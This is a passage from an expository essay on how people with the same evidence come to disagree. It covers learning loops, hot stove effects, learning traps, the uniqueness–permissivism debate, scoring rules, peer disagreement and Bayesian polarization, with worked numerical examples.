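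oₜ ~ P(· | θₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, oₜ, θₜ)

In the first line, what the agent observes next depends on her profile. The second line is the update, which produces a new model from the old model, the new observation and the profile.

For example, after the shared record of ten trials, the fast learner puts the machine's chance of success at 0.03 and the slow learner puts it at 0.47. Suppose someone has meanwhile repaired the machine so that it now succeeds 80% of the time, and each learner will run it again only if their estimate is above 0.3. The fast learner doesn't run it again, so her estimate stays at 0.03. The slow learner keeps using it, and after 20 more runs, when he has seen 30 trials in total, his estimate averages about 0.68.

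After one pass through the loop, the two observers are learning from different data, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem no longer applies to them. Their models still differ because of how they handled the evidence they shared. Takahashi acknowledges that people who seem to be following the same news may have seen very different data in the past.

The loop's first line is also incomplete because it mentions only θ. The fast learner stayed away from the machine because of her low estimate, which belongs to φ. The later paper's version accounts for this by having the agent's model lead to an action, which affects what she observes next. The feedback then revises both the model and the profile.

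### The hot stove effect

Long before Takahashi, the organisation researchers Denrell and March (2001) described a loop like this in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a cold one either. People repeat what went well and drop what went badly, so they find out when they have overrated an option, but not when they have underrated it, because they have stopped choosing it.

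The effect can occur even when people don't avoid the option completely. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers an option whose payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner samples it twice. If the average is positive, she takes ten more samples, and otherwise she takes one more. She then averages all the samples.

If her first two payoffs average +1, they add up to 2, and the ten later ones add nothing on average, so her expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two average −1, her expected final average is −2/3, or −0.67. Later samples dilute a good start much more than a bad one. Across all possible starts, her expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of such learners end up with a negative average.

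In general, for k first samples followed by h more after a good start or l more after a bad one, the average error is

−σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs. A learner who still takes nine more samples after a bad start has an average error of only −0.004. This is the kind of case Takahashi's loop needs. Two learners can see the same two bad payoffs, averaging −1, and do the same arithmetic. The one who samples once more will finish at −0.67 on average, and the one who samples nine more times at −0.18.

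But learners with identical policies will also develop different world models if one has better luck with her first two samples. Different world models are therefore not good evidence that learners have different profiles.

Bayesian learners do better because they take account of how little they have seen. Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average. Even so, when payoffs and priors follow normal distributions and people sample more after a good start, more than half of them end with estimates below the true average across all options. For learners who simply take averages, the bias disappears as they gather more samples, so an error is permanent only if someone stops sampling. Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning also reduces the bias, but it keeps people longer with options that really are bad.

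The evidence from people is mixed. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always gave 3 points, while the other gave 4 points 80% of the time and otherwise nothing, for an average of 3.2. Students saw only the points from the button they pressed. They pressed the better but riskier button 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same point values. Fujikawa attributes the lower figure to a stronger hot stove effect, but comparing two separate groups of people gives only weak support for that.

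The individual results show how far evidence can diverge. Two students never pressed the risky button and one pressed nothing else, so after 400 choices the first two had seen none of the kinds of outcome the third had. A hot stove effect can't explain why those two never tried the button, since they had never had a bad outcome from it. In *Learning, risk attitude and hot stoves in restless bandit problems*, Biele, Erev and Ert used gambles whose odds changed over time, and their typical participant did not learn to avoid risk.

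### Learning traps

The loop is easier to demonstrate when people can also ignore part of what they see. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, asked 101 people to play beekeepers. The cartoon bees varied in four features, such as spots or stripes, which made 16 varieties. Only the quarter of varieties with a particular pair of features, say spots and antennae, were dangerous. Collecting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, and a sting cost 10. One group found out what a hive contained only if they tried to collect honey from it, while the other group always found out.

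Someone in the first group who decides to avoid all spotted bees passes up four of the 12 friendly varieties, but she doesn't see the honey she has missed. Her model is false, and because she avoids the bees, she no longer sees any prediction errors that could correct it.

After 64 trials, Rich and Gureckis tested everyone without feedback. People who had always found out what was in the hive chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen only the results of their own choices. The second group also stuck more closely to rules based on a single feature. They thought 36% of hives were dangerous, compared with 28% in the first group, but this difference was only marginally significant.

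In simulations of the task, learners fell into the trap when they learned to ignore features and saw only the results of their own choices. They did not fall into it when they received the same number of results for randomly chosen hives. The trap therefore came from which results they saw, not from how few. Here a difference in state representation affects what evidence a learner sees later, and that evidence then helps preserve the representation.

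In later experiments, reported in *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) found that people kept falling into the trap despite several changes meant to prevent it. FORRT's catalogue entry of the same title lists a successful replication of the first of these experiments. The gap between the groups was 0.46 standard deviations in the replication and 0.60 in the original.

More experience alone doesn't seem to help. In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024) studied people who had settled on a one-feature rule. In their second experiment, none of the 19 who continued alone found the correct rule in another 64 trials. Of the 25 who could also watch the choices of a partner following the correct rule, a third found it. In a third experiment, people also read a description of the partner's rule, and 80% found the correct rule. In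 *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), the same researchers report that across five experiments, most trapped learners stayed trapped even after watching a partner demonstrate the correct rule.

Some partners followed the other one-feature rule. For example, Alice might avoid bees with spots while Bob avoids bees with antennae. Each approaches friendly bees that the other avoids, so together they have the evidence to correct both rules. But Alice sees Bob avoid half the bees she knows to be friendly, which may make him look incompetent. Fewer than 10% of trapped learners found the correct rule by watching such a partner, and just over 30% did when they could also read the partner's rule.

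These experiments are good evidence that people's choices can keep a false model in place. They are weaker evidence for Takahashi's inference profile, because the researchers varied the feedback and did not measure lasting differences between people. Whether a player came to ignore spots or antennae may have depended on which bees she happened to meet first.

### Debates about AI regulation

Takahashi's main example is the argument over how to regulate AI. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, the public evidence included technical benchmarks, reports from civil society groups and industry assessments of the likely impact. People used the same kinds of evidence to argue for anything from prohibition to voluntary rules. Takahashi describes two typical profiles.

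| Setting | Precautionary | Promotion-oriented |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Gives weight to concerns that are hard to document, such as loss of control | Prefers benchmarks and economic statistics |
| Exploration | Keeps worst cases in play | Concentrates on the main scenarios |
| Stabilization | Favours fixed rules and a high threshold for changing them | Favours flexible rules and easy revision |
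| Horizon | Emphasises irreversible long-term harm | Emphasises medium-term benefits and the cost of delay |

On this account, the two sides also come to believe different causal stories over time. People who have mostly studied successful technologies expect early adoption to lead to trial and error and then to improvement, while people who have mostly studied accidents expect a lack of regulation to lead to more accidents and then to a loss of trust. When a new incident is reported, the first group sees a fixable problem and the second sees a sign of deeper fragility.

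Takahashi calls the contrast schematic and did not measure anyone's profile. The example also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. A company might share a regulator's world model completely and still oppose the rules because it would have to pay for compliance.

The example also fits poorly with another of Takahashi's proposals. Takahashi suggests, as a tendency rather than a theorem, that the four settings collapse onto three axes because all agents have limited computing power, see only part of the world and have to coordinate with others. The axes are abstract versus concrete, easy versus hard for others to check, and order versus freedom. Exploration and stabilization are supposed to share the last axis, with many live hypotheses at the "freedom" end and a high threshold for revision at the "order" end. In the table, the precautionary side has both, so a single position on that axis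 can't describe it.

In the later paper, Takahashi links the framework to personality typologies derived from Carl Jung, including the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) and the related system Socionics. Sensing versus intuition becomes a difference in level of detail, thinking versus feeling a difference between attending to outer and inner states, and extraversion versus introversion a difference between exploring and stabilizing. These differences closely match the three axes of the earlier paper, so it is unclear whether the axes follow from general constraints or from the typologies.

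Takahashi argues that the typologies are a stress test for the theory and not its foundation, that the theory replaces fixed types with continuous differences, and that if people keep describing the same features, something is probably there. The last argument is weak because MBTI and Socionics both built on Jung, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The framework's ability to restate their categories is also weak evidence, since the same paper uses it to restate Plato, Hobbes and existentialism. But readers can drop the typology without losing the rest, because neither the condition on targets nor the loop relies on it.

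### What would count against the account

One could find settings that reproduce, after the fact, the conclusions of almost any two people who disagree. To test the account, a researcher would have to measure people's profiles on one task and use them to predict what those people do on another. If such predictions kept failing, there would be little reason to think that people have profiles at all. Existing results are only mildly encouraging. In Zika and colleagues' study of shock expectations, people kept to one way of learning across versions of the task only somewhat more often than chance. Takahashi leaves measuring profiles, and any quantitative test of the three axes, to future work.

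A researcher could use the bee game to test the loop separately. Some people would choose their own hives, and each of the others would be shown the results of one chooser's choices, so that both people in a pair saw the same outcomes. If the two people in a pair ended up with rules as different as those of people who had all chosen for themselves, the loop would not be contributing to the differences. If they always ended up with the same rule, there would be no sign that people handle shared evidence differently.

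Takahashi insists in both papers that not all differences are equally valid. A critic can ask what an agent's summary preserved and what it threw away, and the answer may show that the agent made a mistake. In the bee game, anyone who wants honey does worse by avoiding every spotted bee. We can call this a mistake because all the players have the same goal. The formula can show that the buyer's count loses 0.45 bits of information about whether the machine changed, but not whether she should have wanted to know.

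## Whether two people with the same evidence can both be rational

Nielsen and Stewart's two polling experts disagreed more after learning the same primary results, although both applied Bayes' rule correctly. Whether both were rational therefore depends on whether both had rational starting probabilities. Some philosophers think at most one of them did. These philosophers defend uniqueness. *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) defines uniqueness as the claim that for any body of evidence and any proposition, only one attitude to the proposition is rational. The attitude might be belief, agnosticism or a particular credence (a degree of confidence between 0 and 1). Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational attitude to a proposition.

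Permissivists think the same evidence sometimes, but not always, allows more than one rational response. Many of them agree that anyone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a credence of 0.5. The dispute is about harder cases, such as what killed the dinosaurs. The philosopher Gideon Rosen used that example to argue that careful, reasonable experts can study the same evidence and still disagree.

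Alvin Goldman pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors at the same trial, for example, bring different lifetimes of experience to it. Schoenfield doubts that such differences explain every reasonable disagreement. The evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that any paleontologist can read. And if small differences in experience counted as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a paleontologist has more evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores in Ohio. This is a good reply, but people in any particular dispute may still have taken in different evidence.

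Schoenfield also argues that uniqueness requires an implausible precision. If uniqueness is true, your evidence determines exactly how confident you should be that more than three hundred elephants exist, and exactly how many black ravens you must see before you may believe that all ravens are black. She doubts that anyone could use a general ability to reason to work out that the number of ravens is, say, 28.

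### White's pill and the replies to it

Roger White, one of the main defenders of uniqueness, argues that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. Suppose the evidence in a trial permits both the belief that the defendant is guilty and the belief that he is innocent. A juror can study the evidence, or she can pick at random between a pill that will make her believe he is guilty and a pill that will make her believe he is innocent. If both beliefs are rational, taking a pill seems as good a way to reach the truth as studying the evidence, and much quicker. That is absurd, so White concludes that the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

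Kelly's "Evidence Can Be Permissive", a reply to White listed in his *Online Papers*, rejects uniqueness for "any agent". Kelly, Schoenfield and Christopher Meacham all reply that White has at best shown something about a single person. Perhaps no juror can regard both verdicts as equally open to her, but it doesn't follow that two jurors can't rationally reach different ones. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, accept that this gap needs filling and offer a new argument that deals with differences between people.

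Schoenfield explains why the juror should refuse the pill. Each person has epistemic standards, which are ways of forming beliefs from evidence that she expects to lead her to the truth. For a Bayesian, these are her priors, including her views on how strongly each possible observation would support each hypothesis. The pill might give the juror a belief that conflicts with her standards, or it might replace her standards with ones she now expects to be less reliable. Either way, she has a reason to study the evidence instead.

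White could ask why the juror trusts her own standards if other standards are equally rational. Schoenfield concedes that the juror can't give a reason that doesn't rely on those same standards. But a defender of uniqueness can't give an independent reason for thinking that his standards are the only rational ones either.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it weakens the link between being rational and being right. If the evidence permits opposite beliefs, you can't conclude that you are probably right just because you reasoned well, since someone with the opposite belief may have reasoned equally well. It also gives people less reason to defer to experts. On Schoenfield's view, an atheist who considers theism equally rational need not defer to a better-informed priest about miracles, because the priest weighs evidence differently.

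Her view also implies that people who learn that their upbringing shaped their standards need not lose confidence in the resulting beliefs, even though they should have refused a pill that would have given them the same standards. She admits that this looks inconsistent, but explains that people should judge such a change by the standards they have when they judge it.

Titelbaum and Kopec argue in *Plausible Permissivism* that the usual arguments for uniqueness either rest on a misunderstanding of permissivism or assume their conclusion. In a later talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, Schoenfield suggests that on some views the two sides disagree about little more than words. The dispute becomes more concrete when applied separately to differences in targets, representations and weights.

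### Compatible answers to different questions

After watching the machine produce SSSSSFFFFF, the buyer concluded "5 out of 10" and the repairer concluded "one switch, after the fifth trial". These conclusions don't contradict each other. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, gives a precise way to describe this. He treats a question as a partition, which divides all the ways the world could be into groups that don't overlap. Each group is a complete answer to the question.

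Ten trials can produce 1,024 different records of success and failure. The buyer asks how many trials succeeded, which sorts the records into 11 groups. Her answer, five, fits a group of 252 records. The repairer asks where the results switched, which sorts the records into 512 groups of two. His answer, after the fifth trial, fits SSSSSFFFFF and FFFFFSSSSS. The actual record is in both her group and his, so both answers are true.

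His answer implies hers, since both of his records contain five successes. But he may never have thought about the total. Seth Yalcin and Hoek have developed question-sensitive accounts of belief, on which a belief is an answer to a particular question and people don't automatically believe everything that follows from it. In one of Hoek's examples, Juliet sees a note with a phone number ending in 6300 and recognises it as Romeo's. Later, in a phone booth, she can't remember his last four digits. She can answer "Whose number ends in 6300?" but not "What are the last four digits of Romeo's number?", although the same fact would answer both.

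People who agree completely can sound opposed when they answer different questions. Mandelkern (2026), in *Mind & Language*, describes a lottery in which Susie holds 450 of the 1,000 tickets and 550 other people hold one each. People naturally say "no" when asked whether Susie will win, but "Susie" when asked who will win. Both answers are compatible with giving her a 45% chance. Holguín defends such answers by proposing that to think something is to guess that it answers the question at hand, which can be rational even at low confidence. Mandelkern leaves open whether people who answer this way are just making a mistake about probability.

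Question-sensitive accounts are controversial. They aim partly to avoid implying that people believe every logical consequence of their beliefs. *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief* (Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal) argues that the accounts solve some versions of this problem but face closely related ones. *Idle Questions* (Kipper 2024) adds that Hoek ties belief too rigidly to action. But neither objection affects the simpler point that answers to different questions can both be true.

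That point does not excuse every disagreement between people with different targets. The buyer gives trial 11 a 0.50 chance of success and the repairer gives it 0.20. These are different credences in the same proposition, so if both people have the same evidence, uniqueness implies that at least one of them is wrong.

### Whether evidence supports anything without concepts

In "The Will to Believe" (1896), William James wrote of "live hypotheses", which *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015) interprets as the propositions a person actually entertains. Someone who has never considered that the machine might change has no attitude to that proposition, so she can't have an irrational one. But the three observers, who each represented the machine's state differently, all gave predictions for trial 11, which were 1/2, 1/6 and 1/7. To show that only one of these is rational, a defender of uniqueness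 needs a rule that doesn't assume one observer's concepts.

One candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. But the result depends on how you list the possibilities. Suppose a different machine succeeds ten times in a row. If you began by treating all 2,048 possible records of eleven trials as equally likely, you should now give the eleventh trial a 1/2 chance of success, because the two remaining records, one ending in success and one in failure, are still equally likely. If you began by treating the 12 possible totals of successes as equally likely, and every order within each total as equally likely too, you should give it an 11/12 chance.

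Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would settle such choices, but Schoenfield thinks he failed. White has defended principles of indifference, but Meacham argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2013) that this defence fails.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that the problem also extends to the words people use to describe their evidence. His example was an invented colour word, "grue". A similar word for the machine is "regular", which describes a trial that is one of the first five and succeeds, or a later one and fails. All ten trials in the shared record are regular, so the add-one estimate gives trial 11 an 11/12 chance of being regular, and therefore a 1/12 chance of success. The same rule gives a 1/2 chance of success when applied to the ordinary word "success".

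There is good reason to distrust the word "regular" here, because it was made up to fit results that were already in, and anyone could invent such a word for any record. But this doesn't explain what would be wrong with the reasoning of someone who had always used the word. A defender of uniqueness could say that some concepts are objectively better suited to prediction, but would then have to explain which ones and why. She could instead say that evidence supports one attitude for each set of concepts. That would come close to permissivism, since people with different concepts could both be rational.

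Even then, a person's concepts would not excuse every failure to consider a possibility. Once someone suggests to the buyer that the machine may have changed, she can understand the idea and check it against the record. If she still refuses to consider it, she no longer has the excuse that it never occurred to her.

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

James also observed that people who want to believe truths and avoid errors have to balance the two aims. Believing everything would secure every truth, and believing nothing would avoid every error. Suppose a true belief is worth R points, a false one costs W, and suspending judgment scores zero. Someone with credence p then does best to believe a proposition when

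pR > (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > W/(R + W)

The repairer thinks the probability that the machine changed is 0.93. If he considers avoiding an error three times as important as believing a truth, his threshold for belief is 0.75, so he believes that the machine changed. A more cautious colleague who considers avoiding an error 19 times as important has a threshold of 0.95 and suspends judgment. They agree on the probability and differ only in how much risk of error they accept.

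Different credences are harder to justify in this way. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* adapts an example from Kelly in which two people have the same evidence about an election and agree that it favours the Democrat. The one who cares more about gaining truth has a credence of 0.7 that the Democrat will win, and the one who cares more about avoiding error has 0.6. Kelly finds it plausible that both could be reasonable, although he does not fully endorse the argument.

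Horowitz tests the idea using scoring rules, which penalize a credence according to whether the proposition is true. If it is true, the penalty for a credence of q is (1 − q)² under the squared rule, −ln q under the logarithmic rule, and 1 − q under the linear rule. If it is false, 1 − q takes the place of q in each formula. The table shows the average penalty someone should expect from various credences if their evidence supports a credence of 0.7.

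| Credence adopted | Squared | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.220 | 0.632 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.220 | 0.639 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.300 | Infinite | 0.30 |

The expected penalty is lowest at 0.7 under both the squared and logarithmic rules, even though they assign very different penalties to confident errors. Rules are called strictly proper when the expected penalty is always lowest at the credence that a person's evidence supports. Under all such rules, updating by conditionalization also minimizes the expected penalty. So if the two people have strictly proper rules and still end at 0.7 and 0.6, the difference must come from their priors. Whether both are rational then depends on whether more than one prior is rational, which is where the dispute between uniqueness and permissivism began.

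The linear rule does change the recommended credence, but it tells someone at 0.7 to become certain. Horowitz argues that improper rules like this lead to strange ways of learning. They also make a person regard some credence other than her own as more accurate, which seems incoherent. This counts against the optimist who learned faster from successes than from failures. He estimated 0.75 for a machine that succeeds half the time, which is the estimate that minimises squared error if errors on successful trials count three times as much as errors on failed ones. That is an improper rule, and caring about truth differently from other people does not justify it.

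Strictly proper rules can rank credences differently when the best one isn't available. In a case from Sarah Moss, an evil scientist will change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8, and you must choose. The table shows that the two options have the same expected score under the squared rule, while 0.6 does slightly better under the logarithmic rule. Horowitz doubts that this rescues the argument drawn from James. She sees no principled way to say which credences a person has available, and points out that people are often unable to believe what they ought to.

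Limited memory or attention might impose such a restriction, though. The two owners who ignored the temperature could keep only one estimate for both warm and cold days, and their different weights led them to 0.5 and 0.7. Each chose the best single number given what mattered to them. But neither number was a good estimate for a day whose temperature they knew, so this defends how they used a limited model, not the model itself.

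### Total evidence and the value of looking

So far, permissivists have offered more support for differences in priors and concepts than for differences in weights. But under what Carnap called the requirement of total evidence, a person's credences should take account of all the evidence she has, so none of these differences can excuse ignoring some of it. Suppose the buyer shares the repairer's priors, including his 50% chance that the machine changed, but uses only her count. Successes and failures are then interchangeable, so she gives trial 11 a 0.50 chance of success. Using the whole record, she would give it 0.20. If she buys whenever this chance is above 0.40, ignoring the order leads her to buy a machine she would otherwise reject.

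In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem that explains why she should have used the order. If evidence is free, a person who plans to conditionalize on it and then choose the best action never lowers her expected utility by looking first. Writing U(a) for the utility of action a, and E for an average over her own probabilities,

max E[U(a)] ≤ E[max E[U(a) | observation]]

where each maximum is over the available actions. The proof is short. Whatever action looks best now will still be available after she has looked. After each possible observation, she can take that action or a better one, so on average she does at least as well.

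The machine with a hidden setting, for example, succeeds 80% of the time on high and 40% on low, and each setting has a probability of 0.5. If buying it gains 10 points on high and loses 12 on low, the expected gain from buying without a trial is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1, so the buyer should decline and get 0. If she can watch one trial and buy only after a success, her expected gain is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 12 = 1.6.

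The theorem uses a person's own probabilities to measure the value of evidence. If a buyer is certain that the success rate is fixed, she expects to gain nothing from knowing the order, so ignoring it is consistent with the theorem. The theorem can't be used to show that her certainty was a mistake.

The theorem applies only when evidence takes no time, effort or money to gather, but paying attention takes time and effort. If watching the trial takes time worth 2 points to the buyer, she does better not to watch. Two people with different jobs can therefore have good reasons to notice different things. The Indonesian seaweed farmers also had good reason not to check pod size, since they thought it didn't matter, although not checking probably cost them income.

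The requirement of total evidence is hard to apply to someone with limited attention, because it is unclear what evidence he "has". If a farmer has all the evidence that reached his eyes, he broke the requirement by ignoring the sizes of his pods. If he has only what he noticed, he may have met it, and the criticism should be about where he looked. But on that reading, two farmers who noticed different things have different evidence, so a defender of uniqueness can accept that both are rational. Dorst's critics are different, because they also ignored what their failure to notice aggression implied. Good's proof assumes that people take account of such implications. When they don't, more free evidence can make them worse off.

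### What to do on learning of a disagreement

Suppose two people with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions and then learn that they disagree. Aumann's theorem implies that they would agree if they shared a prior and their posteriors became common knowledge, but permissivists deny that rational people must share a prior. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, addresses the problem using the idea of an epistemic peer. You count someone as a peer on a claim if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it.

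His equal weight view is that when a peer disagrees with you, you should think yourself no more likely to be right than she is. More generally, your confidence that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the issue through, to being right in a disagreement under those circumstances. If you already knew that your friend thinks badly in hot weather and the day is hot, you can favour your own answer. You can also favour it if you calculate your share of a modest restaurant bill as $28 and she says $280, as long as you would have expected beforehand that an answer that absurd would be her mistake.

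Elga defends the view by imagining two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If you gave yourself a 70% chance of being right in each disagreement, after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right about 70 times. You would conclude that you were the better judge, although your only evidence was that your friend kept disagreeing with you. Elga considers it absurd to reach that conclusion this way, even if it is true.

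This counts directly against the extra weight view, which says you may favour your own conclusion just because it is yours. It also challenges the right-reasons view, which says that whoever judged the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion and the other person should switch. Kelly has argued that you can know about such a disagreement and still rationally keep your original view. The right-reasons view has the advantage of accounting for how well each person reasoned, but it is hard to follow in practice because each person thinks she judged the evidence correctly.

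Schoenfield argues that disagreement should lower your confidence when it suggests that you may have reasoned badly. If you know that the case is permissive, meaning that the evidence permits both conclusions, the other person can be rational without you having reasoned badly, so you may keep your view. But people can apply this advice only if they can tell which cases are permissive, and they often disagree about that too.

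The equal weight view seems to require people to give up almost every controversial opinion. Elga replies that in political and moral disputes, people rarely count their opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and about souls, rights and when doctors may withhold treatment. Even setting aside her reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. The equal weight view may then require Ann to become more confident when Beth disagrees. If she was 70% sure of her position but had expected to be right in 90% of their disagreements, she should move to 90%. Elga's reply lets people keep their convictions, but it also means that disagreement corrects people least when they disagree about most things.

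Peers are even harder to identify when two people are answering different questions. The buyer may be excellent at estimating success rates and the repairer at spotting faults, but being good at one is little evidence of being good at the other. They do disagree about trial 11, but neither can judge who is more likely to be right without knowing whether the order of the trials matters, which is the point in dispute.

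Averaging 0.50 and 0.20 would be a poor solution, and Elga's view doesn't generally require it. The repairer already gives the buyer's fixed-rate model a 7% weight in reaching 0.20. To reach 0.35, he would have to raise that weight to about 53%, even though the record they both saw favours a change in the rate by 13 to 1.

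## Finding which difference lies behind a disagreement

The buyer gives trial 11 a 0.50 chance of success and the repairer gives it 0.20. Before they can judge which figure is better, they need to know why the figures differ. They may be asking different questions, using different variables or weighing errors differently. They may also have different priors or private evidence, distrust a source, believe what suits them, or want different things.

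### Comparing predictions

A difference in targets is the easiest to check. Someone can show the buyer the full record and ask her the repairer's question. If she then decides that the machine probably changed and lowers her figure for trial 11, the two disagreed only because they were answering different questions. If she studies the order of the trials and stays at 0.50, the disagreement has another cause.

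Asking people what they would predict in cases that haven't happened yet helps distinguish a difference in representation from a difference in learning rate. The table gives these predictions for five observers from earlier sections.

| Observer | Chance that trial 11 succeeds | Chance that trial 12 succeeds if trial 11 does |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks one constant rate | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Slow learner (learning rate 0.05) | 0.47 | 0.50 |
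| Tracks the last outcome | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Believes in one change, after trial 5 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Fast learner (learning rate 0.5) | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The last three observers all expect trial 11 to fail, but their answers about trial 12 differ widely. Dividing the change in someone's prediction by her prediction error gives the fraction of the error she used. For the fast learner, this fraction is 0.5 after every trial. For the observer who tracks the last outcome, it would be 0.66 after a success on trial 11 and 0.13 after another on trial 12, because the first success changes the machine's state and the second doesn't. A steady fraction therefore suggests a fixed learning rate. An uneven one could come from a change of state, but some people also adjust their learning rates as they go.

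Telling the first two observers apart is harder and would take a long run of further trials. After 90 more failures, for example, the constant-rate observer would expect success 6% of the time and the slow learner 0.5%.

### Values, private evidence and distrust

People can agree on every prediction and still want to do different things, like the two owners who disagreed about a repair only because one cared more about later savings. Asking such people for their probabilities separately from their decisions would show that they don't disagree about the facts. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI risk, divides each side's premises more finely, into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. It notes that the two sides remain divided although both want AI to benefit humanity.

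Private evidence is also easy to check for in principle, because people can tell each other what they know. If the repairer has heard a grinding noise and tells the buyer, their disagreement should shrink. If it doesn't, the buyer may not believe him.

Shared information can push people apart when one of them distrusts its source. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that a technician has fixed a machine, and the technician says it is fixed. One of them thinks such reports are right 80% of the time, so her estimate rises to 80%. The other thinks they are right only 30% of the time, so his estimate falls to 30%. A second, independent report of the same kind would move them to 94% and 16%.

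*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism in reactions to testimony about climate change. It suggests that more data on the benefits of vaccines may do little to persuade someone who thinks science is corrupt, and that evidence about how science works may be more persuasive. One way to test for distrust is to present the same finding through a source that both people accept.

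### When priors alone drive people apart

People with different priors often update their beliefs in the same direction. If an observation depends only on the hypothesis in dispute, and two people agree on how likely the observation is under each hypothesis, they must agree on which hypothesis it favours. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, prove that they can disagree about this when something else also affects the observation. For example, two people who see that white is winning an unfinished chess game will draw opposite conclusions about which player is stronger if they disagree about who is playing white.

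They apply this to a well-known 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each side became more convinced of its original view, and many psychologists took this as a clear case of irrationality.

Jern and colleagues show how two Bayesians could do the same. Alice assigns a probability of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime, but only 0.2 that most experts think it does. Bob's figures are 0.2 and 0.8, so each thinks most experts probably disagree with them. Both assume that if most experts are right, a study reaches the correct answer 90% of the time, and that if most experts are wrong, researchers' bias makes either result equally likely.

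The chance of getting one study of each kind is then 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 if the experts are right and 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 if they are wrong, so mixed results are evidence against the experts. Alice and Bob each expected the experts to disagree with them, so by Bayes' rule Alice's probability of deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

Alice and Bob can end up further apart even though each study moves them in the same direction. If they read the negative study first, both become less confident that the death penalty works, with Alice falling to 0.67 and Bob to 0.07. The positive study then raises both, but Alice ends above her starting point and Bob below his. Lord and colleagues' participants mostly followed this pattern. However, supporters who read the negative study second became slightly more convinced that the death penalty works after reading it, which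 the Bayesian account doesn't predict. Lord and colleagues did not report how much the answers varied, so this may have been chance.

Such cases are not rare among the possible combinations of probabilities. When Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities at random for three structures of this general type, the beliefs of two simulated people moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials. But the researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show what the people in the 1979 experiment were thinking.

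They therefore controlled the priors in an experiment where 417 people diagnosed a fictional patient. The patient had one of four diseases, which fell into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. People first judged which class was more likely, then saw two test results that pointed to diseases in different classes.

An example from the paper shows why the details of the prior matter. Suppose the diseases in one class have probabilities of 5% and 30%, and those in a second class have probabilities of 25% and 40%. A test identifies the right disease 70% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. If one of two results points to the 5% disease and the other to the 40% disease, the first is probably wrong, and the probability of the second class rises from 65% to 82%. If the results had pointed to the 30% and 25% diseases instead, the probability of the second class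 would have fallen.

Under Bayes' rule, people should have become more confident in their original judgment in one condition, less confident in another, and neither in a control condition. Some people also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. Among them, 43% became more confident when they should have, compared with 22% in the control condition, and 63% became less confident when they should have, compared with 39%. Among people who weren't asked this question, answers still shifted in the right directions, but 40% became less confident when they should have become more confident, which was the most common response in that condition. The experiment shows that priors can contribute to polarization in real people, though many of them did not follow Bayes' rule.

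### Checking for motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to reach the conclusion they want, can also leave both sides more convinced. Asking what a person would have concluded from other evidence helps to distinguish motivated reasoning from a difference in priors. Two positive studies would have taken Alice to 0.96, and two negative ones would have brought her down to 0.54. Beforehand, she gave mixed results a chance of about 40% and each of the other outcomes about 30%. Weighted by these chances, her possible final probabilities average exactly 0.80, which is where she started, so she couldn't have predicted that reading the studies would make her more convinced.

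In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that standard Bayesian assumptions make predictable polarization irrational whatever people's priors, including the different background beliefs that Jern and colleagues consider. (He rejects those assumptions and argues that predictable polarization can be rational.) So it is useful to ask people, before they see the evidence, which results would lower their confidence. If they reliably become more convinced whatever the results, priors alone can't explain it.

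That still doesn't prove a motive, because the critics in Dorst's lecturer example became surer of a false view without any wish to believe it. A researcher can test for a motive directly by varying which conclusion benefits people while keeping the evidence the same.

### Similar answers from different representations

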